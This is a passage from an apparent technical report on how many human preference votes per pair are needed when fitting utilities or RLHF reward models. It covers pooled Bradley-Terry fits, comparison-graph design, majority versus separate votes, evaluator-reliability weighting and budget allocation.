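The two bounds are not directly comparable, because the one for ZPG limits the squared length of the gradient and the one for Sign-SZPO limits the length itself. The average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length. Taking the square root of ZPG's bound, term by term, therefore gives a bound of the second kind:

expected ‖∇V‖ = O( √(Hd/T) + d(log M)^(1/4)/M^(1/4) + √H d^(3/4)/N^(1/4) )

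Both guarantees now improve with the square root of the number of updates and the fourth root of the number of pairs. ZPG's remaining term falls with the fourth root of M, and Sign-SZPO's falls with the fourth root of D because ε_D is of order H/√D. Sign-SZPO uses single votes on large batches of trajectories instead of repeated votes on one pair. Which approach is more practical depends on whether it is easier to find another evaluator or to have one evaluator compare more trajectories.

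The main experiments in the 2025 paper use two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with one pair of trajectories per update and 101 simulated evaluators, rather than one, for each pair. Zhang and Ying argue that this gives Sign-SZPO no unfair advantage, since a majority of 101 is equivalent to a single, more expert evaluator. But that evaluator would be very good, because the majority's link is about eight times as steep at zero as that of one of the 101 evaluators.

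These experiments do test the effect of a wrong link function. ZPG assumed a logistic link throughout. When the simulated votes followed a logistic link, ZPG's average return on HalfCheetah was 1,734, against 1,589 for Sign-SZPO. When the votes followed a linear link, ZPG fell to 1,346 and Sign-SZPO only to 1,542. The pattern on Hopper was similar, with smaller differences. These averages cover 50 training runs each, so they are more reliable than the grid results. More votes per pair would not have prevented ZPG's drop, which comes from inverting the wrong link.

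Some later zeroth-order methods still use repeated votes, which Sign-SZPO gave up. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds on ZPG and also asks M evaluators whether a single trajectory is harmless, then estimates the probability of harmlessness from their answers. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which trains several agents at once, uses M queries for each pair of trajectories. It notes that a pretrained preference model could supply the answers instead of people. That would make a large M cheap, but every answer would then contain the same model's errors, which repeated queries would not average out.

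## Does a utility fitted to many pairs need more than one judgement per pair?

A pooled fit estimates all the utilities together from the individual votes. Unlike ZPG, it never converts a single pair's vote share into a gap, so it can learn from one vote per pair. Its accuracy depends mainly on the total number of votes and on which pairs they cover, although repeated votes matter in a few situations.

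### How votes on different pairs combine

Suppose a project compares a new essay once with each of twenty reference essays, all with a known utility of 0, and the new essay wins 15 times. Each pair has only one vote, so the utility gap estimated from any single pair would be infinite. But under Bradley-Terry, the new essay has the same chance of winning each comparison. The twenty votes are therefore equivalent to twenty votes on one pair, and the new essay's estimated utility is ln(15/5) = 1.10.

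In practice the other essays' utilities are also unknown, and they differ. The usual pooled fit is maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Suppose that items i and j receive M_ij votes, of which Y_ij favour i, and let p_ij = F(u_i − u_j) be i's win probability. The fit maximises

sum over all pairs of [ Y_ij ln p_ij + (M_ij − Y_ij) ln(1 − p_ij) ]

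Under Bradley-Terry, setting the derivative with respect to u_i to zero gives a simple condition:

votes won by item i = sum over its opponents j of M_ij × p_ij

The fit adjusts the utilities until every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Chance errors in single votes partly cancel in these totals, whether the votes compare the item with one opponent or with twenty.

Votes on one pair can also help estimate the gap in another pair that shares no items with it. A reward model may never see the same chatbot response in two pairs, but every vote affects the same parameters. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies a simple case in which utility is a weighted sum of k known features. It extends an earlier result for Bradley-Terry to a wider class of link functions. With one vote on each of N pairs, the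 typical error of the fitted gaps, averaged over the judged pairs, is at most of order √(k/N), so four times as many pairs halve the bound.

An assumption about the shape of the utility can link pairs too. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate one person's utility for money from noisy choices between lotteries. They assume that utility rises with money, but more slowly as the sum grows, so a choice about one sum also limits the possible utilities of other sums.

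### What a vote adds

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. With plenty of data, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately the reciprocal of the Fisher information. One vote on a pair carries p(1 − p) of information about the gap, which is 0.25 for a gap of 0, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.02 for a gap of 4. M independent votes carry M times as much, so the variance is approximately 1/(M p(1 − p)), the same as the log-odds expansion gave for a single pair.

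With many items, the information is a matrix with one row and one column per item. The entry for items i and j is −M_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij), and the diagonal entries make each row sum to zero. Collecting M votes on every pair instead of one multiplies every entry by M and divides the approximate variance of every estimated gap by M.

Votes on new pairs add information too, so this does not mean that a project should repeat its pairs. How much they help a particular gap depends on the comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a line between any two items that evaluators have compared. Han and colleagues treat this graph as an electrical circuit. Each line is a wire whose conductance is the information from that pair's votes. The wire's resistance is the reciprocal of its conductance, which is the variance of the gap estimated from those votes alone. The effective resistance between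 two items, which a meter would measure across the whole circuit, approximates the variance of their gap in the pooled fit.

Suppose that three essays, A, B and C, have equal utility and that the project can afford 300 votes. If 150 votes compare A with B and 150 compare B with C, the estimated utility gap in each pair has a variance of 4/150, or about 0.027. A and C are compared only through B, so the two variances add, and the estimated gap between A and C has a variance of about 0.053.

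Now give 100 votes to each of the three possible pairs. Each wire has a resistance of 0.04. A and C are joined by a direct wire and by a route through B with a resistance of 0.08. Parallel routes add their conductances, so the effective resistance is

1 / (1/0.04 + 1/0.08) = 0.027

All three gaps now have a variance of 0.027. Adding the third pair has halved the variance of the gap between A and C without increasing that of the other two gaps, even though each of those pairs has lost a third of its direct votes.

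### An error bound for any comparison graph

The main theorem of Han and colleagues, from October 2026, limits the error for any pair of items, including pairs that evaluators never compared. For n items,

error of the gap between i and j ≲ √(R_ij × ln n) + (ln n)²/λ₂

R_ij is the effective resistance, and ≲ means "at most a constant times", where the constant grows exponentially with the range of the true utilities. λ₂ is the spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. It is close to zero if only a few votes connect two large parts of the graph. When n is large and λ₂ grows faster than (ln n)², the bound holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − 1/n².

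The resistance term covers random scatter. The spectral-gap term limits the error caused by the link function's curvature, including the bias. A pooled fit therefore still has a bias, but new pairs can reduce it as effectively as repeated votes can, as long as they strengthen the connections across the whole graph.

If all n items have similar utilities and each possible pair receives M votes, then R_ij = 8/(nM) and λ₂ = nM/4. Apart from the slowly growing logarithms, the bound depends only on nM, which is approximately the number of votes that involve each item. If every item instead has d comparison partners in a well-connected graph, the effective resistance is about 8/(dM). To leading order, an item with 20 partners and one vote per partner is measured as well as an item with 10 partners and two votes per partner.

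Han and colleagues test single votes in a simulation with up to 16,384 items, whose utilities cover a range of 3. Each pair receives one vote with a small probability and otherwise none. As the number of items rises from 2,048 to 16,384, the average number of partners per item rises from about 34 to 96, and the largest error in the estimated utility gap between any two items falls from 4.08 to 2.31. These errors are still large, but each is the largest among millions of pairs. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for a sample of 500 pairs contain the true gap about 95 per cent of the time.

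A second simulation uses a less tidy graph, the record of men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 63,314 pairs who met, about twice each on average. The simulation keeps this schedule and generates new results from fitted utilities. For nine pairs of players, four of which had never met, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent of the time. The average error from curvature was at most about a tenth of the standard error. Both simulations generate their results from the Bradley-Terry model, so they show that a pooled fit can work with few votes per pair if that model is correct.

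### One hundred items and 9,900 votes

A set of 100 items has 4,950 possible pairs, so 9,900 votes are enough to judge every pair twice, or 990 randomly chosen pairs ten times each. Either way, an item takes part in 198 votes on average. The table compares these designs with two extreme ones, using effective resistances for items of equal utility. The standard error is the square root of the variance, here averaged over all 4,950 gaps.

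| Design | Pairs (N) | Votes per pair (M) | Typical standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Random pairs | 990 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Star: one item against each of the others | 99 | 100 | 0.28 |
| Chain: each item against the next | 99 | 100 | 1.16 |

Judging every pair twice is only slightly better than judging 990 randomly chosen pairs ten times each. The random design has about 9 per cent more variance, and roughly half of that increase comes from some items having fewer partners than others. If two items had only 11 partners each, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 0.27. Giving every item 19 or 20 partners avoids this imbalance.

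The star and the chain have the same N and the same M, but the chain's typical error is four times the star's. In the star, any two items are at most two judged pairs apart. In the chain, the first and last items are 99 judged pairs apart, and the standard error of their gap is 2.0. The average variance over judged pairs is exactly 0.04 in all four designs, but the designs differ in how accurately they measure the gaps between items that evaluators never compared.

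Choosing pairs at random is safe here because 990 pairs are far more than needed to connect the graph. With 230 random pairs and 43 votes on each, about one of the hundred items would have no votes. With 99 random pairs and 100 votes on each, about 13 items would have none, and the data could not determine their utilities.

A connected graph can also have a weak point. Suppose the project compares all pairs within two groups of 50 items but only one pair across the groups, with four votes on each pair. This takes 9,804 votes. Gaps between items in the same group have a standard error of 0.20, but gaps between items in different groups have a standard error of about 1.04, because only four votes compare the groups. Collecting more votes on that pair would be worthwhile, but so would comparing other pairs across the groups.

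### The best possible rate

No cleverer estimator could make much better use of the votes. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive minimax rates, which describe the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. They assume that the utilities lie within a known range, since without such a limit the worst-case error is infinite. For the best comparison graphs, the squared error summed over all n items is of order

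n²/(NM)

Maximum likelihood achieves this rate up to a constant. The total number of votes appears in the formula, but M does not appear separately.

Judging every pair equally often achieves the best rate, as do the star and the expander, a graph in which each item has few partners but no large group of items is poorly connected to the rest. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders with few partners per item for small budgets, because a complete graph of 100 items needs 4,950 votes to judge each pair once, while an expander with ten partners per item needs only 500. For the chain and for the two weakly linked groups, the error is at least of order n³/(NM). This agrees with the calculation for 100 items, where the chain's variance is 34 times that of the complete design.

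If the only goal is to estimate the gaps within the pairs that evaluators judged, the average squared error, weighted by votes, is of order n/(NM) for any connected graph.

Shah and colleagues also tested five graphs using human judgements, recruiting 140 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each of three tasks: comparing the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Each worker received pairs from one of the graphs, and each fit used the votes of five workers. The complete graph generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest, as the theory predicts. Shah and colleagues warn that real data may depart from the predictions when the assumed model is wrong.

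### When the fitted utilities are infinite

A pooled fit can still produce infinite utilities. Zermelo and later Lester Ford found the exact condition for avoiding them. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) expresses it as a requirement that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every vote, we must be able to get from any item to any other by following the arrows, a property called strong connectivity.

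One vote per pair can satisfy the condition if the votes form loops. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the fit is finite and gives all three items the same utility. A chain or a star has no loops, so every pair needs at least one vote in each direction, and one vote per pair is not enough. For a chain of 100 equal items, it takes 12 votes per pair to meet the condition with 95 per cent probability. In the two-group example, if the items are equal, the four votes on the linking pair would be unanimous one time in eight, and the fit would then place one group infinitely far above the other.

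Ford's condition can only be checked after the votes are collected. Bong and Rinaldo give a test that a project can apply to a planned design, if it has some idea of the true utilities. If the spectral gap λ₂ of the information matrix is at least 2 ln n, the fit is finite with probability at least 1 − 2/√n. For 100 items the threshold is 9.2, and if the items have equal utilities, judging every pair once gives λ₂ = 25, which passes easily. But the test is very cautious. The chain that needs 12 votes per pair would need about 37,000 to pass it.

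Shah and colleagues limit the utilities to a fixed range, which also keeps the estimates finite. Bong and Rinaldo object that the right range is often unknown.

### When new items bring new unknowns

Han and colleagues construct a case in which more votes per pair reduce the error much faster than usual. Two central items have utilities of 0.69 and −0.69, so their gap is 1.39. Evaluators never compare them directly, but compare each of them M times with each of 2,046 other items, all with a utility of 0. For large M, the error of the estimated gap between the central items is approximately

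3/√(2,046 × M) × (a standard normal variable) + 3/(4M)

The random part shrinks as the number of other items grows, but the bias of 3/(4M) doesn't, because each additional item brings 2M more votes and another unknown utility that the fit has to estimate from those votes alone. Only more votes on each of these items will reduce the bias.

In the simulation, the error falls in proportion to 1/M while the bias dominates, then in proportion to 1/√M. The change comes at about M = 201, or 822,000 votes in total. But the bias is small throughout this range. At M = 50 it is 0.015, about 1 per cent of the true gap, and it dominates only because the random error is even smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.009.

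A bias of this size matters mainly for confidence intervals. In another simulation with 8,192 items, Han and colleagues gave 20 of the items many more comparison partners than the rest. The average error of the estimated gaps among these 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their 95 per cent intervals contained the true gap much less often than they should have, because the intervals had become so narrow that even a small bias could make them miss it.

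### Methods that still estimate each pair separately

Some methods that combine many pairs first turn each pair's votes into a gap, then use least squares to find the utilities that best match these gaps. Chen's earlier warning that such conversions need enough votes on every pair applies to these methods.

For these methods, the two main designs for 100 items no longer perform almost equally well. If all the items have equal utility and each of the 4,950 pairs gets two votes, about half the pairs will be unanimous, and their estimated utility gaps will be infinite. With ten votes on each of 990 pairs, this will happen to only about two pairs.

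The half-vote correction removes the infinite estimates but not the bias. With two votes per pair, the estimated gap averages 0.74 when the true gap is 1 and 1.23 when it is 2, however many pairs the fit uses. An analyst using least squares should therefore prefer fewer pairs with more votes each. Fitting the individual votes by maximum likelihood avoids the problem.

### Nearly tied pairs

Ge and colleagues also prove a negative result that at first seems to contradict the good performance of pooled fits. In their passive learning setting, the pairs come from an unknown distribution that the learner cannot influence. The learner must predict the truly better item in new pairs from the same distribution, with an error rate of at most ε. They show that under Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's model and any other noise whose distribution is continuous at zero, the number of votes required grows exponentially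 with 1/ε for some distributions of pairs.

The proof uses a distribution that always produces the same pair. The two items are so close in utility that a vote is right with probability at most about ½ + e^(−1/ε), which is 0.500045 for ε = 0.1. By the normal approximation, finding the better item by majority vote with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 300 million votes.

This result also holds with repeated votes, because the proof already relies on repeated votes on one pair. It is consistent with the √(k/N) bound for pooled fits, which concerns the size of the error in the gap. A fit can estimate a gap of 0.0002 very accurately and still get its sign wrong. Under the criterion used in the negative result, this is a complete failure, even though choosing the wrong item would lose almost no utility.

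The number of votes becomes manageable again if nearly tied pairs are rare enough. Ge and colleagues prove this for distributions that spread the items' features sufficiently evenly. Another solution is active learning, in which the learner chooses the pairs. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the set of possible feature weights. A wrong answer would discard the half that contains the true weights, so the algorithm collects many votes on each pair and follows the majority unless the vote is close. A close vote is also useful because it indicates that the true weights lie near the boundary between the two halves.

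With ten features, Bradley-Terry noise and a target error of 0.1 in the weights, the theorem guarantees success if each question is repeated for on the order of 14,000 votes. It doesn't show that this many votes are necessary. The same paper's bound for pooled fits requires only one vote per pair, and it also covers the weights themselves if the judged pairs differ enough in every combination of features.

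## Should the M votes be merged by majority or kept separate?

A pooled fit can use every vote, but many projects first replace the votes on each pair with a majority label, which is right more often than a single vote. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares the two approaches on the same N × M votes. Merging reduces accuracy and exaggerates the utility gaps if the link function is right, but it can give the better ranking if the link function is wrong and M is large.

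### Comparison as classification

Cheng and colleagues study binary classification, such as deciding which of two species a photograph shows. Each photograph has a list of features x, and an evaluator labels it +1 with probability F(w·x), where w·x is the sum of the features weighted by the numbers in w. Evaluators share the same w and vote independently.

Learning from comparisons is a case of this model if an item's utility is a weighted sum of its features φ. The utility gap between A and B is then

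w·φ(A) − w·φ(B) = w·(φ(A) − φ(B))

The input x is therefore the difference between the two items' features, and the label records which item won. Liu and colleagues observe in their survey of RLHF that fitting such a reward model under Bradley-Terry is a logistic regression on these differences. For a chatbot's reward model, the features could be the 4,096 numbers that a network such as LLaMA 7B computes from a prompt and response. The theory applies only if these features stay fixed, but developers usually retrain the whole network.

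The separate-vote estimator runs the logistic regression on all N × M votes. The majority estimator runs the same regression on the N majority labels, with ties broken by a coin toss.

Cheng and colleagues measure two errors in the fitted weights w. The first is the error in the direction of w, which determines how the utility orders any two items. If the feature differences are spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 9 degrees between the fitted and true weights puts one pair in twenty in the wrong order. The second, the calibration error, also includes the error in the length of w, which sets the size of the utility gaps between items and therefore the win probabilities.

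The table shows how the results depend on M when there are many pairs with normally distributed features. In every case the variance is also proportional to 1/N, so adding pairs reduces it.

| | Separate votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct link: variance of the direction | falls as 1/M | falls as 1/√M |
| Correct link: fitted scale ÷ true scale | 1 | grows as √M |
| Wrong link: variance of the direction | levels off | falls as 1/√M |
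| Wrong link: fitted scale ÷ true scale | roughly constant | grows as √M |

### Why majority labels waste votes

If 25 evaluators judge the example pair, whose true gap is 1, the majority picks the better item 99.3 per cent of the time. It would do so about as often if the gap were 2 or 3, so the majority label gives very little information about the size of the gap. A vote count, such as 18 to 7, would give much more.

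A majority label is informative about the gap only if its outcome is uncertain, which requires a win probability within about 1/√M of one half. Cheng and colleagues point out that when the features are normally distributed, only about one pair in √M is this close to a tie. M merged votes are therefore worth only on the order of √M separate votes.

The next table gives the share of the Fisher information about a pair's gap that remains after merging, assuming a logistic link.

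| True gap | M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 1 | 62% | 49% | 6% |
| 2 | 37% | 17% | under 0.01% |

For a gap of 2, a majority label from five evaluators contains less information about the gap's size (0.087) than a single vote does (0.105). Merging loses less information on near-ties, which partly offsets this over a whole dataset. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, five merged votes are worth at most about 2.9 separate ones for learning the direction.

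The loss from merging therefore depends on how common near-ties are. Suppose the share of pairs with a gap below some small ε is proportional to ε^b. Cheng and colleagues show that the variance of the direction estimated from majority labels is then proportional to M^(b/2 − 1). When b is close to 0, near-ties are very common and the loss is small. Normally distributed features give b = 1 and the 1/√M rate in the table. When b is above 2, near-ties are so rare that a larger M makes the estimated direction worse.

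This happens because majority labels remove most of the votes for worse items. The labels are then almost perfectly consistent with some utility function, which drives the fitted utilities towards infinity. The chain and the star of the previous section have no loops, so when merging leaves one label per pair, the fitted utilities are infinite for any M.

### How much the gaps grow

The majority estimator treats each majority label as if it were one person's vote. For the example pair, three evaluators produce a correct majority with probability 0.822, and five with probability 0.876. With endless data on such pairs, the fitted gap is

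M = 3: ln(0.822/0.178) = 1.53

M = 5: ln(0.876/0.124) = 1.95

when the true gap is 1. These fits are accurate descriptions of panels of three and five, but they overstate how often a single person would choose the better item. More pairs would not correct the error. With normally distributed features and a large M, the inflation factor for the whole utility is approximately 0.91√M.

The inflation factor grows with the gap. At M = 5, a gap of 1 becomes 1.95 and a gap of 2 becomes 4.25, because a majority's win probability does not follow a logistic curve. Cheng and colleagues assume that the part of the feature difference that affects utility is independent of the rest, which prevents this distortion from changing the estimated direction. Without that assumption, majority labels can change the order of items.

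Suppose that answers have two features, accuracy and clarity, with true weights of 1 and 2. Half of the pairs differ by one unit of accuracy and the other half by one unit of clarity. Fitting the utility to majority labels from five evaluators gives weights of 1.95 and 4.25. If one answer is better by 2.1 units of accuracy and the other by 1 unit of clarity, the first is truly better, by 2.1 to 2, but the fitted utility gives the second a higher score, by 4.25 to 4.10. Fitting to the separate votes would recover the true weights.

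An analyst who has only the majority labels may be unable to undo the inflation. Cheng and colleagues prove that a different number of evaluators, with a utility on a different scale and a suitably different link, could produce the same labels. The analyst therefore needs to know both M and the link to recover the scale. Even then, when the features are normally distributed, the variance of the best possible estimate of the scale grows in proportion to √M.

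### When inflated gaps matter

Uniform inflation is harmless if the utility is only used to rank items, but it matters when someone interprets the gap between two items as a degree of confidence. In the example pair, the majority fit at M = 5 implies that 88 per cent of people would prefer the better item, when the true figure is 73 per cent.

The inflated utility also matters in RLHF, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the two responses in the example pair were equally likely before training and β, the strength of the push towards high scores, is 1, the better response gets 73 per cent of their combined probability under the true utility and 88 per cent under the inflated one. A developer who adjusts the penalty after looking at the finished policy would largely correct for this.

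Adjusting the penalty does not help when the utility has to be weighed against another quantity with a fixed scale. Suppose a developer deducts 1.5 points from any response that contains an unsupported claim, and the better response in the example pair contains one. Its true advantage of 1 would not outweigh the deduction, but the inflated advantage of 1.95 would.

### Wrong links and large panels

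In the lower half of the first table, the fit uses a different link from the evaluators' true link. The same mismatch occurs when panel members share one utility but differ in how carefully they judge, because the average of logistic curves with different slopes is not logistic.

With separate votes, the variance of the direction is then proportional to

mean squared link error + (mean variance of a vote)/M

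The link error is the difference between the fitted and true win probabilities of a pair. Extra votes reduce the noise in estimating a pair's win probability but not the link error, because the fitted curve would still be wrong even if that probability were known exactly. The effects of link errors on the fitted direction cancel only over many pairs. With majority labels, the fit keeps improving as M grows because it depends increasingly on near-ties, where any smooth link is close to a straight line.

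This advantage requires large panels. If the true link is Thurstone's and the analyst fits Bradley-Terry, the win probabilities differ by about one percentage point, a squared error of about 0.0001. A single vote has a variance of about 0.2, so the variance of the average of M votes falls to that level only when M is about 2,000. If the link error is typically five percentage points, the two are equal at M = 80. With five votes per pair, this larger error raises the variance by only about 6 per cent, whereas merging the votes raises it by about 75 per cent in the earlier example with normally distributed gaps. So for panels of ordinary size, doubts about the link are a weak reason to merge, at least when the aim is to get the order right.

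### Three experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on image labels rather than comparisons. The BlueBirds dataset has 108 photographs of two similar-looking species, indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, each with 39 labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. A pretrained network turned each photograph into 25 features. For every M from 1 to 35, they fitted one estimator to the majority votes and another to the separate votes, then tested both on held-out photographs, repeating this 100 times. Both estimators made fewer classification errors as M grew, but the one fitted to separate votes was significantly more accurate and better calibrated.

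The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each. Evaluators were unanimous on more than 80 per cent of them, and on the full dataset the two estimators performed almost equally well. Cheng and colleagues therefore selected 441 images on which at most 90 per cent of evaluators agreed. On this subset, with up to 45 labels per image, the estimator that used separate votes improved more as M grew than the one that used majority labels. The advantage of keeping votes separate thus depends on having enough items on which evaluators disagree.

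The third experiment used the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, with labels drawn at random from a neural network's predicted probabilities. Separate votes gave lower test error than majority labels and two methods that estimate each evaluator's reliability. This was expected because the separate-vote estimator assumed exactly the model that generated the labels, and all the simulated evaluators were equally reliable. The real datasets are better evidence, since a logistic model is unlikely to describe their labels exactly. No experiment showed a wrong link function causing majority labels to outperform separate votes.

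Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, analyse the same choice for several standard loss functions, including some designed for noisy labels. They conclude that separate labels are preferable when labels are often wrong or evaluators are few. This need not conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that merging does the least harm on hard problems, because their hard problems are those with many near-ties, while the noise in Wei and colleagues' result is the rate of wrong labels. With three or five evaluators per pair, the results of both papers favour separate votes.

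### Vote shares as labels

Instead of keeping a record of every vote, an analyst can train on the share of votes for each item, known as a soft label. If a share s of the evaluators choose A and the model predicts a win probability of p, the usual penalty is

−[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

The soft-label penalty equals the average of the penalties for the M individual votes. When every pair has the same M, soft labels therefore give the same fit as separate votes. When M varies, the plain soft-label fit gives every pair equal weight, so a single vote on one pair counts as much as ten votes on another. Multiplying each pair's penalty by its number of votes corrects this.

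According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a single hard label is still the more common choice, although soft labels have improved predictions in several settings. How answers are converted into vote shares also affects the gaps. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) prepares soft labels from four preference datasets. In one of them, MultiPref, "clearly better" and "slightly better" each count as one vote, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side. This discards the evaluators' statements about how large the gap was.

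Vote shares are also a noisy standard for testing a model. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that the squared difference between predictions and observed shares is a biased estimate of the true calibration error. On average it is too large by p(1 − p)/M, the variance of the share. For the example pair with five votes, even a model that predicted the exact win probability would appear to be off by about 20 percentage points. This excess is the same for every model, so it does not change which model does best on average.

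### Weighting evaluators by reliability

Keeping the votes separate also makes it possible to give more accurate evaluators more weight. Suppose three people are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking the best one alone. The best rule gives each person a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is their accuracy. The weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first person outvotes the other two even when they agree.

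The evaluators' accuracies are usually unknown. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate them, for clinical measurements of patients. Their method first treats the majority labels as the truth and calculates how often each evaluator agrees with them. It then weights the votes by these estimates to get better labels, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. The full version estimates a table of error rates for each evaluator, which can show that someone calls too many pairs a tie.

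The method assumes that an evaluator is equally accurate on every item of the same true class. This fits comparisons poorly, because people make more mistakes when the gap is small. A later model called GLAD lets accuracy depend on both the evaluator's ability and the item's difficulty. For comparisons, the utility gap can play the part of difficulty:

win probability of A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × gap))

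Cheng and colleagues show that a fit using all the votes and the evaluators' estimated abilities regains the 1/M rate if those estimates approach the true abilities. Their proof assumes that the same M evaluators judge every item.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to chatbot arenas, where people vote on pairs of answers and each chatbot has one overall score. The method estimates the chatbots' scores and the evaluators' abilities together. An evaluator who votes at random has an ability near zero, and one who systematically prefers weaker chatbots has a negative ability. Reversing the signs of all the scores and abilities would leave every win probability unchanged, so the method requires the assumption that most evaluators are responsible. In simulations that perturbed evaluators' votes, the inconsistency of the scores was 30 per cent of that under traditional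 Elo. Part of that gain may be unrelated to evaluators' reliability, since traditional Elo scores also depend on the order of the votes.

### What one vote per item can reveal

With one label per item, the standard Dawid-Skene method cannot distinguish good evaluators from bad ones, because each evaluator's label is also the majority label and so every evaluator appears perfect. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reports that even with the more usual three to five labels, the small improvement over majority voting has not persuaded many practitioners to use the method.

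Khetan and colleagues solve the problem by training a model on all the labels and estimating each evaluator's reliability from their agreement with its predictions. They then retrain the model with these estimates and repeat the process. This works because the model combines labels from many items, as a pooled fit does.

However, each evaluator has to label many items. Suppose that all pairs have a gap of 1 and that the model orders 90 per cent of them correctly. A normal evaluator agrees with the model on 68 per cent of pairs, while someone who clicks at random agrees with it on 50 per cent. The difference is 1.2 standard errors after ten votes and 3.7 after a hundred. The model must also not memorise its training labels, because it would then agree with every evaluator, including the random ones.

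### Reliability estimates on chatbot preferences

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply a Dawid-Skene model to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses judged by 227 evaluators. They use the inferred labels for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. In a further step, they give less weight to pairs on which reliable evaluators disagree. The table shows how often the trained version of Llama-3-8B beat an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks.

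| Labels used for training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident pairs removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Reliability model | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Reliability model and pair weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The reliability model improved results on both benchmarks, but it also changed which pairs were in the training data. It classified 29 per cent of pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent under equal voting, and training excluded ties. Removing the pairs that evaluators said they were least confident about achieved almost the same improvement on Arena-Hard, but only about a quarter of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2, so the reliability estimates may contribute something beyond filtering.

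Results on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, raise further doubts about where the gains come from. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its evaluators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first answer recorded for each pair as coming from one evaluator, the second from another, and so on. Most results still improved, even though the method had no information about which person had given which answer. In MultiPref, which identifies its evaluators, most of the evaluators with very low estimated reliability had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

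Another way to measure reliability is to ask the same person again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting evaluators by how consistent their answers are over time and under changes in the wording or order of the options. Unlike Dawid-Skene, this would not count a steady minority opinion as error, but it would use up judgements on repeated questions.

Huang and colleagues compare their method only with equally weighted votes merged into one label per pair, so their experiments do not show whether their method beats keeping the votes separate. Soft labels would be the natural comparison, since they need no information about who cast each vote.

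## With a fixed budget, is it better to repeat a pair or judge a new one?

A second vote on a pair makes that pair's result more reliable, but the same money could pay for a vote on a new pair. The better choice depends on what a new pair costs, how much pairs differ from one another, and how the votes will be used.

### A formula for the best number of votes

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot's responses to an old one's. The developer draws N prompts at random, shows both responses for each prompt to M evaluators, and averages the new chatbot's share of the votes across the N prompts.

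This average is uncertain for two reasons. Prompts differ in their win probabilities, so another sample of prompts would give another average. The variance of these win probabilities is the between-pair variance, B. The votes on each prompt are also noisy, and the average variance of one vote around its pair's win probability is the within-pair variance, W. If evaluators err independently,

variance of the average = (B + W/M)/N

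Extra votes per pair reduce only the term W/M, while extra pairs reduce the whole variance.

Let a new pair cost c and a vote cost e. A budget of T then pays for N = T/(c + eM) pairs, and the variance becomes

(B + W/M)(c + eM)/T = (Bc + We + BeM + Wc/M)/T

Only the last two terms depend on M. One grows with M and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best M = √(cW/(eB))

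If new pairs are free, the formula gives zero votes per pair, so the best feasible choice is one. Repeating a pair becomes worthwhile when new pairs are expensive compared with votes, or when votes are noisy compared with the differences between pairs.

For example, suppose the win probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so the within-pair variance is twice the between-pair variance. If a new pair costs as much as eight votes, the best M is √(8 × 2) = 4. The table shows what a budget worth 1,200 votes buys in this case and when pairs are free.

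| Votes per pair (M) | Pairs, if each costs eight votes | Standard error | Pairs, if free | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 4.3 points | 1,200 | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 120 | 3.7 points | 600 | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 100 | 3.5 points | 300 | 2.0 points |
| 8 | 75 | 3.7 points | 150 | 2.6 points |
| 16 | 50 | 4.3 points | 75 | 3.5 points |

When pairs are expensive, the exact number of votes per pair matters little. Any number from two to eight gives a standard error within about 6 per cent of the smallest.

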